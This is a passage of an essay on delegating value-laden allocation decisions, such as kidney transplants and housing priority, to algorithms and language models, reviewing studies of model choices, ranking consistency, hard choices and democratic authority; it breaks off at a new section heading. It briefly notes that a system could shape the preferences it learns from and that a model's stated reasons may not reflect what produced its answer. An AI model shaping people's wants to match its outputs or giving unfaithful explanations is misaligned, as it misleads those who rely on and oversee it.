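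Even perfectly measured preferences may be a poor guide. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a machine might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences she reveals through her behaviour, those she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. He gives three objections to following revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious, and people with few opportunities may learn to want very little.

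A program that followed people's informed preferences would avoid some of these mistakes. But it would have to estimate what people would want in circumstances that never arise, and well-informed people can still be cruel. Gabriel concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices."

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons, which a score leaves out. Freedman's respondents counted heavy drinking against a patient more than skin cancer. Some may have thought that drinkers deserve less help, and others that drinkers would damage the new kidney. If a drug protected transplanted kidneys from alcohol, the second group would have no reason to keep the penalty, but a program that had learned only the size of the penalty would keep applying it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence about values.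 They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate.

Later writers mostly accept this criticism but disagree about what should replace preferences. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, and admits that this would rule out very many preferences that people have. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgements, RLHF and training a model on written principles all fail to justify a controversial answer when reasonable people disagree.

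Written principles also need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites studies in which the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training. Judgements about particular patients could help a hospital board work out how much each of its principles should count, so preference learning remains useful even to people who would rather start from principles.

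A system can also change the preferences it learns from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, we cannot tell a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want. If a hospital's program favoured the young for 20 years, the public might come to see this as natural, and a new survey would seem to confirm the program's weights.

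### From "most people would" to "we should"

Preference learning answers one version of the argument, because a program can rank outcomes using values it has learned. But "most people would give the kidney to Ben" is another fact, and an "ought" follows from it only with a further premise, for instance that public opinion ought to decide who gets kidneys.

Freedman and colleagues accepted that premise only in part. They put the number of transplants ahead of any score. They also left race out of the comparisons, because most people in the first survey did not consider it an acceptable basis for priority. They note that the program might have learned to use race if they had included it. Respondents might then have rejected racial preference as a principle while showing it in their choices. The team had good reason to follow the principle, but they could not have learned that from the choices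 alone.

A board could use a learned ranking as advice without making it the standard. A program trained on one member's past decisions could flag a new choice that does not fit them. She might find that she had misread a patient's file, or realise that she now thinks age should count for less, in which case the program needs correcting.

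## How do language models judge who should get a scarce good?

Anyone can describe Ana and Ben to a chatbot, ask who should get the kidney, and receive an answer with reasons, although nobody has written an objective function for the case. The argument that machines cannot choose ends does not fit such language models. It dates from a time when computers followed rules that people had written for them. In that argument, a machine calculates or models causes, and somebody else ranks the outcomes. AI can also do more than model causes. In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that other programs could check line by line. No such checker exists for ethics, and researchers who want to know how well a model judges usually compare its answers with people's.

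### Fourteen pairs of patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave language models 14 choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differed in age, in how much they drank and in how many relatives depended on them. Nine of the pairs differed in one feature only, and the other five required a trade-off. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model went through the whole set 60 times, and the team compared the results with answers that people had given in an earlier study. (Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) described the humans as doctors, but Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State University's own account, says they had no specified medical training.)

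Like most human respondents, the models mostly favoured younger patients over older ones and lighter drinkers over heavier ones. Most respondents also favoured patients with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models matched the respondents' preference when patients differed only in their number of dependants, but not when they also differed in age or drinking. These differences do not show that the models were wrong, because people disagree about whether favouring parents is fair. Saving a parent also helps the children, but a rule that favours parents makes a childless patient's life count for less.

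The respondents went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, and the models in only 0.2% to 6.2%. For a model, "the majority" seems to mean its own most common answer, because Claude could hardly have scored as low as 6.2% if the figure included its disagreements with people about dependants. The study also compares many people with one model at a time, which is a little like asking one person the same questions 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using a model would put every case to the same system, so patients would face the spread of that system's answers.

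The team also gave the models the eight patients from the 2020 kidney-exchange survey. All the models agreed with the respondents about which two patients should come first and which two last. Among the other four, the respondents generally favoured younger patients over lighter drinkers but made an exception. The DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Philosophers often criticise rules like these because they let no amount of one consideration outweigh another. The survey used only two ages, so we can't tell whether the DeepSeek models would have been as strict about a gap of one year.

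In cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion, most models often took the less popular side. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours a patient would work after the kidney transplant, and less to waiting time and obesity. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly all of the 14 cases, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

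Further training fixed some of this. The team trained four smaller open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The most accurate, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of the choices before training and 77% afterwards, about as many as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When a coin flip was included as an option, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models did now flip coins, but over 60% of their flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the flips that people made. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because people differ about when to flip and the models saw a description of the patients but not of the person choosing.

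### The smoker and the coin

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) gave a very different impression of newer models. It covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The newest, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, came out in April 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since then.

Two patients again need one kidney. They are alike except that one smoked, drank heavily or took drugs, which can lead to kidney failure. That patient has since stopped, and the doctor expects both to do equally well after a transplant. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient who had never taken the risk, 3.2% gave it to the other patient, and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random in 82.6% of trials.

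The models chose randomly, but not because they thought the smoker blameless. They and the human respondents rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The human respondents' ratings hardly depended on whether the patient could have known about the risk, so the table gives a single average for those ratings.

| | People | Models, if the patient knew the risk | Models, if the patient could not easily have known |
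|---|---|---|---|
| The patient was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| The patient was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Deciding on the basis of the behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Not getting the kidney would be the patient's own fault | 4.84 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Share who gave the kidney to the other patient | 67.6% | 24.2% | 7.5% |

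When the patient knew the risk, the models rated the patient about as responsible as people did, but most of the models did not allocate the kidney on that basis. Hosseini and colleagues also read five models' explanations. Some models rated the patient highly responsible and still chose randomly, and in 97% of these cases the explanation acknowledged the responsibility and then cited fairness or equal treatment. Extended reasoning made random choices slightly more common (88.0%, against 81.5% without it).

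Some of Hosseini and colleagues' results make it less certain that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedure, as they conclude. When they asked about the kidney without the other questions and scenarios, the share of random choices fell to 64%. They also tested five models with "decline to choose" in place of "decide randomly". The models chose to decline in 59% of trials, compared with 79% for random choice under the original wording. Declining leaves the kidney unassigned, which should not satisfy somebody who wants both patients to have an equal chance. Part of the pattern may therefore be a reluctance to make a choice that could look discriminatory, which companies may have trained into their models. The models' explanations do not rule this out, because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

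Models rarely flipped a coin in the first study but nearly always chose randomly in the second. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the patients in the first study differed in age, health or dependants, which many people accept as grounds for priority. Drinking could count there too, since it might damage the new kidney. In the second study, the doctor had ruled out that risk, so blame was the only reason left for preferring one patient. The studies also used mostly different models, so changes in training may explain part of the difference.

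### Hundreds of households in order

A housing office may have to rank hundreds of households, whereas a surgeon with one kidney needs only the first name on the list. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this kind of ranking, using records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where staff score each household's vulnerability with questionnaires. Because the records were confidential, the team could use only models that ran on its own computers. It chose two small ones, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which were far weaker than the best models of 2025.

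The models compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and a program combined these comparisons into a ranking. The team did this twice for each model and for each of three groups: single adults, families and young people. It measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one reverses the other. A model's two rankings of the same group had correlations between 0.03 and 0.48. For young people, DeepSeek's second ranking was almost unrelated to its first. The features that seemed to drive the rankings also changed from run to run, and some of them only recorded that the household had not answered a question.

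Agreement with the city's official scores was even lower, between −0.20 and 0.22. This is harder to interpret because the prompt asked which household should get priority for transitional housing, not which was more vulnerable. A judge who wanted the housing to go where it would do the most good could reasonably disagree with a vulnerability score. Critics have also found biases in one of the official scores.

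The rankings predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly. Among single adults, the better official score ranked a household that received intensive help above one that did not 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. Among families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than random guessing. The decisions also depended on whether suitable housing was free at the time, so no ranking could have predicted them very well.

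The team could use larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for ten pairs of households whose details were already public. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again. When given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, all but GPT-3.5 tended to favour the household at lower risk. Local policy puts the most vulnerable first, so a city that adopted one of these models without checking might have reversed its own priorities, even though the model's answers were usually consistent.

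### Going round in circles

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) returned a year later to the problem of unreliable rankings. When an office asks a model to compare pairs, the program that combines the answers always produces a ranking, even if the answers are inconsistent. They suggest first checking how often the model contradicts itself.

Suppose a model compares four households. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it prefers all three to D. The first three answers form a *circular triad*, because no ranking of A, B and C can agree with all of them. The coefficient of consistency, which two statisticians introduced long before language models, is:

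consistency = 1 − (circular triads found)/(largest possible number)

For an even number of households n, the largest possible number of circles is n(n² − 4)/24, which is 2 when n is 4. The model has one circle out of a possible two, so its consistency is 0.5. A model with no circles scores 1. A model that chose at random between every pair in a long list would score about 0, because a quarter of all groups of three would form circles by chance, which is close to the maximum.

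A high score for consistency within one run does not mean that the model would produce the same ranking in another. A judge who shuffled the households each morning and kept to that order all day would never contradict herself during the day, but her rankings on different days would be unrelated. A model might also give the same circular answers in every run, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. It would then produce the same ranking each time, but the order of A, B and C would depend on how the program breaks the circle. Consistency within a run and consistency between runs therefore need separate tests.

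The team tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a small version of DeepSeek R1 on the St. Louis households and on patients in an emergency department. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen was the most consistent between runs in all four, but had the most circles in three of them. More comparisons made the rankings steadier between runs but did not make the answers less circular. An office could estimate the rate of circles from a sample of about 30 households, but it would need a much larger trial to estimate the stability of the final list.

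These tests used small models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The method is still useful because it needs no agreed list of right answers, but it can't detect a perfectly consistent bias. If a model always put single men last, that bias would not create circular preferences and would recur in every run.

### Are people any better?

A model's faults matter less if the people it might replace have worse ones. Suppose 83% of people would give a kidney to one patient and 17% to the other. Two people picked at random would then disagree about 28% of the time, so the patient's chances would depend a good deal on who made the decision. The same person also sometimes answers differently when researchers repeat a controversial kidney choice. A model that always gives the same answer at least treats similar patients alike, and it isn't affected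 by tiredness.

That is an advantage, but not all variation among people is noise. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households, and that these households gained more from it. The caseworkers may have noticed something that the scores did not measure. Variation also limits the damage from a single bad judge. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose cases she handles, but if a whole city relied on one prejudiced model, it could harm everyone there, and applying again would not help them.

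There is some evidence that people value models' moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another part of the research, people also rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

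Readers may simply like the way models write. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without saying which were which. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage in such comparisons to its style. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers tried to guard against this effect by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before asking for its own. They describe their pilot study as extending the earlier findings about high-quality advice to people with experience of ethical decisions.

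Even with style held equal, ratings measure how convincing readers find an answer, so a reader who would have made the same mistake as the model will not mark it down. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such studies because the column's questions are so difficult. Most of those questions also concern how one person should treat friends, relatives or colleagues, and good advice on them does not show that a model can rank strangers for housing. But the results make it hard to argue that a machine's moral reasoning is obviously worse than a thoughtful person's.

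### Do moral truths fit together?

Ethics might still be harder for models to learn than other subjects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that a model can overcome gaps and errors in its training data because all true statements belong to a "relatively simple web of truth". In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz thinks this is plausible for subjects such as geography. A model that learns that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York, and can reject a text that denies it. Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and people can infer some of them from others.

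He doubts that truths about values are like this. Value pluralists hold that there are several distinct values, which often conflict and can't all be measured in a common unit. If they are right, it may be true that the surgeon ought to give Ana the kidney because Ana joined the list first, and also true that she ought to give it to Ben because he would gain more years of life. When two claims in geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but the surgeon may have made no mistake, and if she gives the kidney to Ben she can reasonably regret what this does to Ana. A model could not infer from the claim about waiting that the claim about years is false, or deduce from either how many months of waiting should count as much as a year of life, so it would depend more heavily on whatever its training data happened to cover.

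Utilitarians would reject the pluralist premise. Even if it is true, values have some structure that a model can use. If two cases are alike in every relevant way, the same patient ought to get the kidney in both, and an option that is worse by every value is worse overall. The models that Dickerson and colleagues trained must have found some regularities in people's choices, since they could often predict new choices, but predicting what people choose is easier than working out what they ought to choose. People cannot rely on a neatly ordered set of moral truths either. The argument gives a reason to expect ethics to be hard for both people and machines, and it favours people only if they have some other way of resolving conflicts.

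Queloz thinks that when a person acts, nobody else can judge for her what is most important to her. Somebody choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting can ask an AI for every relevant consideration and even for a recommendation, but she must still decide whether to follow it, and her decision should be true to who she is. Queloz allows that a model could help by listing considerations she had overlooked.

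This argument is convincing for choosing a career but less so for allocating a kidney. Ana and Ben want a decision that the surgeon can justify to both of them, not one that helps her discover something about herself. They would be alarmed to learn that a surgeon with a different personality would have chosen the other patient. The surgeon does have to decide whether to act on a model's advice, but the same is true of a colleague's advice or a hospital board's rule.

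### What would count as getting it right?

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from an ethicist's judgements of example cases. MINT Research explains that the program needed one definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Testing a language model on Ana and Ben raises the same difficulty, because the model's answer has to be scored against a standard, and people disagree about the right answer.

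The simplest standard is the majority's answer. It is easy to measure and works well where nearly everyone agrees, as when one patient is better placed in every respect. But if respondents split 53% to 47%, it treats the larger group as right and the smaller as wrong. The majority may be prejudiced or badly informed. A model could also score perfectly without showing that people disagreed.

Dickerson and colleagues also want models to represent the spread of people's views. This would help a model advise a board, which would learn more from "about half of people would choose Ana, and these are their reasons" than from a verdict alone. But it is a strange aim when the model itself makes the decision. If 83% of people favour Ben, a program that copied the spread would give Ana the kidney 17% of the time. The kidney would be allocated by a lottery with odds set by a survey, and even the people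 who chose Ana might not think that was fair.

Another approach is to assess the model's reasoning. Assessors can check whether it gets the medical facts right, answers the strongest objection, applies its stated principle in other cases, and gives the same verdict when the patients are listed in a different order. James Moor suggested a similar approach for decisions with fuzzy standards. But the assessors' values will affect their marks. They would probably agree that the order of the patients should not matter, though they might disagree about whether having dependants should.

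The models that chose randomly between the smoker and the other patient do badly if they are judged by agreement with most people. They also do badly if they are judged by how closely they match the distribution of people's choices, since only about 29% of people chose randomly. If they are judged by the quality of their reasoning, they may have done better than the respondents, who held a patient almost as responsible when the risks of smoking were hard to know as when the patient knew them. A hospital testing a model has to choose among these standards before it can interpret the results.

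## Is something lost when a machine chooses, even if it chooses well?

Step 5 of the argument is that human choice must supply the ranking of outcomes. Most objections to delegation so far have concerned mistakes, such as a badly chosen target variable or an inconsistent model. Suppose developers corrected all of these, and a machine chose as well as a thoughtful person. Anyone who still wanted people to choose would have to show that choosing matters apart from its results. Philosophers have tried to show this in several ways, some of which work better for choices about one's own life than for allocation among strangers.

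### Why people want to choose

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of why people want what happens to them to depend on what they choose. One reason is that choosing tends to get them what they want. A diner who orders for herself usually gets a meal she likes better than one a stranger would have picked, although this depends on how well she knows the food.

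Choosing can also express what the chooser thinks and feels. If a man wanted only to give his wife the anniversary present she would like best, he could let her pick it. He chooses it himself so that it will reflect his feelings and thoughts about her. Finally, being able to choose can mark a person's standing. If parents choose their adult daughter's husband in a society where people normally choose their own spouses, she may reasonably feel that they are treating her as incompetent, even if the match is good.

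A machine that chooses well removes only the first reason. But the third may not require people to make many choices themselves. According to the journal editorial *The concise argument*, the philosopher Tom Walker holds that in healthcare, being offered a choice can matter even to a patient who doesn't take it up. A patient may not care which of two similar antibiotics she gets, and may trust her doctor to pick, but still mind if nobody asks her. By the same reasoning, she could let a program pick without losing standing, as long as she made the decision to use it.

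The offer of a choice has to be real. Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms and conditions without reading them. A patient with two minutes to accept or reject a program's treatment plan is in much the same position.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some patients cannot choose their treatment because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Doctors then usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people.

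Suppose 100 patients are alike in everything the model records, and 80 of them would refuse a ventilator. A model that predicts refusal for everyone is right 80 times, while relatives with average accuracy are right 68 times. But the model is wrong about all 20 patients who would have wanted the ventilator. Relatives would be right about 13 or 14 of them if they predicted both answers equally well. The model gives more patients overall what they would have chosen, but fewer of those with unusual wishes. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings and past decisions, which might serve these people better.

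If the predictor is accurate, Scanlon's first reason supports using it. His second seems to count against it, because a forecast based on other people's answers does not express who the patient is, but the relatives' guess is not her choice either. As for her standing, she has had a say if she signed a form while she was well asking doctors to use the predictor.

The difference between predicting a choice and making one is clearer when the patient is awake. A surgeon who is 99% sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask her, because the prediction is only evidence of what she will say and the surgeon needs her consent. She may also have no preference to predict until she has thought about the question.

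### Sorbet or pie

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has developed a theory of choices that remain open even when the chooser has all the information she needs. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, begins with dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You might conclude that they taste equally good, but Chang offers a test, the *small-improvement argument*:

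1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the plain pie.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally good. If they were, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet.

The two desserts can still be compared, since a large slice of pie is clearly better than a thimbleful of sorbet. Chang says they are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Two options can be on a par when they differ greatly in kind but have roughly the same overall value. Careers in law and philosophy may be on a par for somebody who wants both financial security and intellectual excitement, and a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would not make law the better choice.

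In such a choice, Chang argues, the reasons that come from the options themselves run out, and people can create a new reason by committing themselves. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may thereby give herself most reason to become a philosopher. Another person in the same position could commit to security and have most reason to become a lawyer. This works only where the other reasons leave the question open, so nobody can create a good reason for murder by committing to it. Chang thinks it is also rational to drift into a career, for instance because it is the path of least resistance, but that people shape who they are by what they commit to. If she is right, a program could pick an excellent career for someone and still deprive her of the chance to make it her own through commitment.

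### Can a program represent a hard choice?

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Bryce Goodman, a philosopher who works on AI, argues that parity limits what machines can decide. He explains that machine learning needs an objective function that turns everything good and bad about an option into one number. If a program gives the sorbet and the plain pie the same score, the pie with cream must score higher than the sorbet. If it gives them different scores, it ranks one above the other. So no set of scores can match the judgement of someone who finds the sorbet on a par with both pies.

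In work on preference learning, Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour cannot reveal a person's goals without further assumptions. Goodman concludes that a person facing a hard choice may have no preference to reveal until they have chosen.

His main example is less convincing. He argues that rival definitions of fairness are on a par, so only people can commit to one. The theorems about COMPAS show that the definitions conflict, but not that they are on a par. One may be better, as Brian Hedden thinks. People disagree about fairness, but many are quite sure of their own view and do not find the choice hard.

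*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) examines programs that pursue several objectives at once. Many use fixed weights to add the objectives up into a single score, as a driverless car may do with safety, comfort and progress towards its destination. Others list every option on the frontier, where a gain on one objective means a loss on another. This list includes easy choices as well as hard ones. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the frontier, since only the second provides any cake.

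Wang suggests a fix that has not been built or tested. A program could contain several reasonable scoring rules with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard when the rules give different answers. Suppose Ana has waited five years for the kidney, and Ben, who would gain 10 years of life from it, has waited three. Two rules both add the years of life gained to the years waited, but one multiplies the years waited by 0.5 and the other by 1.5.

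| Years Ana would gain | Scores if a year of waiting counts as 0.5 | Scores if it counts as 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ana 10.5, Ben 11.5 | Ana 15.5, Ben 14.5 | Hard choice |
| 8.5 | Ana 11, Ben 11.5 | Ana 16, Ben 14.5 | Hard choice |
| 9.5 | Ana 12, Ben 11.5 | Ana 17, Ben 14.5 | Ana |

An extra half-year for Ana does not settle the choice, but an extra year and a half does. Adding cream likewise did not settle the choice of dessert. Goodman's limit therefore applies to programs that reduce everything to one score, and developers can build other kinds. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) similarly argue that algorithms can compare very different things if they can return parity as a result. Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the board allowed only weights between 0.5 and 0.9, Ben would come out ahead at both ends of the range in the first row, and the choice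 would no longer count as hard.

Language models can already say that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang argues that they are predicting text, not weighing objectives of their own. This matters less if we only want a warning, which a model could give without having objectives. Wang also doubts that a model could learn to give the warning reliably, because people's choices rarely show whether they found the options hard to rank, equally good or merely uncertain. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone who finds tennis and football on a par, commits to tennis and from then on behaves as though she had always preferred it.

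### Handing the choice back

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will go on making choices for people, not just advising them. She proposes that developers design machines to recognise hard choices and leave those to a human. She says a machine that is only uncertain may flip a coin, but the way the options compare in a hard choice never makes a coin flip permissible.

Wang objects that a driverless car cannot stop to consult its passenger whenever safety and comfort conflict, and that there is nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. The second objection is awkward for Chang because she allows drifting. If someone may become a lawyer because it is the path of least resistance, it is hard to see why she may not let a program pick at random. Chang could answer that a drifter at least picks the career for some reason, even if she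 does not stand behind it. That difference seems small for a holiday, though perhaps not for a career.

Critics can also deny that parity exists. Villiger lists other explanations of hard choices: we may not know which option is better, "better" may be a vague word like "bald", or the options may be impossible to compare. Someone unsure whether law or philosophy would suit her would probably still be unsure if lawyers' pay rose slightly, even if one career really would be better. Chang replies that ignorance cannot explain the dessert case, because you are the authority on how things taste to you. But people have no such authority on how a career will turn out, or on whether Ana's claim to a kidney outweighs Ben's. If ignorance makes those choices hard, better forecasts or better moral reasoning might resolve them, and a machine might supply either.

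Even people who accept parity can get help from AI. Villiger describes someone torn between a career in medicine and one in philosophy. Talking to a chatbot might help her realise that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others' well-being. She might also find a reason in its text that she had not considered, and make it her own. Villiger thinks she would go wrong only if she asked which career to choose and simply did what the chatbot told her.

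A machine might one day resolve a hard choice the way Chang says people do, by changing its priorities. Wang says no known technology lets AI systems revise their own objectives as freely as people do, and doubts we should want such a technology. A system that could change its priorities to choose between Ana and Ben might also change them in ways nobody intended.

### When the choice affects strangers

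These arguments apply less well to the surgeon. Ana and Ben want the kidney, and neither gains anything if the surgeon expresses her personality by choosing between them. Chang's account of commitment doesn't suit her either. Chang says that a commitment needs no one else's recognition and that a person can drop it the next moment. That is acceptable for someone choosing a career, but Ben could reasonably object if he lost the kidney because his surgeon had committed herself that morning to prioritising waiting time.

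Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice, not on its stakes or whether it is personal. It doubts that there is always a correct answer about whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. Perhaps there isn't, but we can't infer from the structure of the choice who is entitled to settle it. Only you can commit yourself to a career, whereas a commitment about who receives kidneys has to come from a body that can act for all the patients, such as a hospital board or a legislature.

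Such a body can make the hard choice once, when it adopts a rule. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for distributing livers in the United States. They recorded how many patients died under each rule, how much access varied between regions and how far the livers travelled. They used the results to discard rules that were worse than another in every respect, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, a program can use it to rank the patients for each liver.

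A coin toss is also easier to defend for choosing between strangers than between careers, where there are no competing claims to treat fairly. If Ana's and Ben's claims are on a par, a coin toss gives them equal chances and keeps the surgeon's personal leanings out of the decision.

### Bearing the moral weight

People may object to a machine's decision because of how it treats the person affected. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) argues that when a decision will change someone's life, a human should take responsibility for it and face what it means for that particular person. The argument mainly concerns judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people affected. The objection would stand even if the machine always reached the same conclusion as a human expert. A judge who merely reads out a program's sentence denies the defendant *recognition respect*, the respect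 everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent.

Susienka adds that a statistical forecast is about people who resemble the defendant, whereas he deserves a judgement about his own case. She thinks that AI systems cannot provide the missing respect, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. Asking a person to sign off on the output may not help either, because that person will feel pressure to go along with the program and may take the blame for a system they only partly control.

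Yet we accept many allocations in which nobody weighs the individual case. Oversubscribed schools often draw lots, and a waiting list may give Ana the kidney because she joined it earlier. Few people think a lottery insults the children who lose it. Some parents would feel worse if an official had carefully compared their child with another and chosen the other. A fixed rule can also protect the relationships that Susienka values, since a doctor who treats both Ana and Ben can fully support each of them only if she doesn't have to choose between them.

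Susienka could answer that a lottery judges no one, whereas a program that scored Ben's character would judge him without anyone taking responsibility for the judgement. That difference is real, and it suggests that her argument is strongest where a decision judges a person, as in sentencing or ranking patients by how far they were to blame for their illness. Counting years on a waiting list involves no such judgement. People can also take responsibility for a rule without deciding every case, for example if the board defends it in public and a doctor explains the result to Ben in person. And a human decision does not guarantee respect, since an official in a hurry can treat people dismissively.

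Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave the details to public debate. She allows exceptions, such as for people who have faced so much prejudice that they would prefer a machine. The philosopher John Tasioulas also supports such a right. Susienka cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq as another supporter, but his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines several possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in hearing reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually deal better with problems such as discrimination. That would not satisfy Susienka, whose complaint does not depend on errors, but it might help a defendant facing a prejudiced judge more than a right to a human decision would.

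### Who may change the rule

Suppose a machine devised an excellent policy for allocating kidneys that no legislature could change. Citizens could object even if they agreed with the policy, just as they could object to a wise foreign government taking over their hospitals. Susienka quotes the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that in a democracy every mature person must take part in forming the values that regulate their life together. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh time spent waiting against years of life gained, and those who lose the vote should be able to argue for a change and try again. Weizenbaum feared that people would have no basis for challenging a computer's output once no human was responsible for it.

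If the machine's policy would save 50 more lives a year than the one voters prefer, following this argument means letting 50 more people die each year for the sake of self-government. Most of us accept some loss of this kind, since we do not let panels of experts overrule elections whenever they know better, but few would accept unlimited loss. The argument does not assume that machines reason badly or lack feelings, and it applies equally to a human expert whom nobody can remove.

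But it mainly concerns who sets the rule, not who applies it. A legislature that lets a program apply its rule to each kidney keeps its authority if it can inspect the results and change the rule. IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025) suggests a similar division of labour, in which people work out the rules and machines apply them, returning the hard cases to people. This works only if machines can recognise a hard case, an ability Wang finds missing from current designs.

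Setting a rule and applying it are not always separate. If a rule gives priority to patients in "exceptional need", whoever applies it has to decide what counts as exceptional, and after a thousand cases these decisions amount to a policy. Susienka also argues that people who apply a rule to real cases keep asking whether it is good. A surgeon might notice that the waiting list favours patients whose doctors refer them early, and press the board to change it. But people who handle individual cases can also miss a pattern, as doctors seem to have done in the American hospital that used cost as a proxy for need.

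Citizens might also vote to let a machine set the rules. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and she takes this as a sign of how little people trust one another and their institutions. Such a vote would be compatible with democratic authority as long as voters could reverse it. They would need more than a legal right to do so, because a health service that had let a program set its priorities for 20 years might no longer employ anyone who knew how to set them without it.

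## What has happened where allocation was handed to algorithms, and who set the values?

A legislature that lets a program apply its rule keeps its authority only if people can find out what the program does and change it. Several public bodies have now used algorithms long enough to show whether people can do this. When something goes wrong, the mistake may be one of fact (the program predicts badly), of value (people would reject its aim), or of authority (the wrong people set the aim, or nobody can correct it).

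| System | What it calculates | Who set the priorities | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British livers | Years of life gained from a transplant | Transplant specialists | Redesign under way |
| American lungs | A score that combines several aims | The transplant network's board, after asking professionals and the public | In use since 2023 |
| South African hardship grants | Whether an applicant has an income | The national government | A court struck down parts of it |
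| Amsterdam welfare applications | Whether an application needs investigating | City officials and politicians | The city dropped it after a pilot |

### Five years of life from a liver

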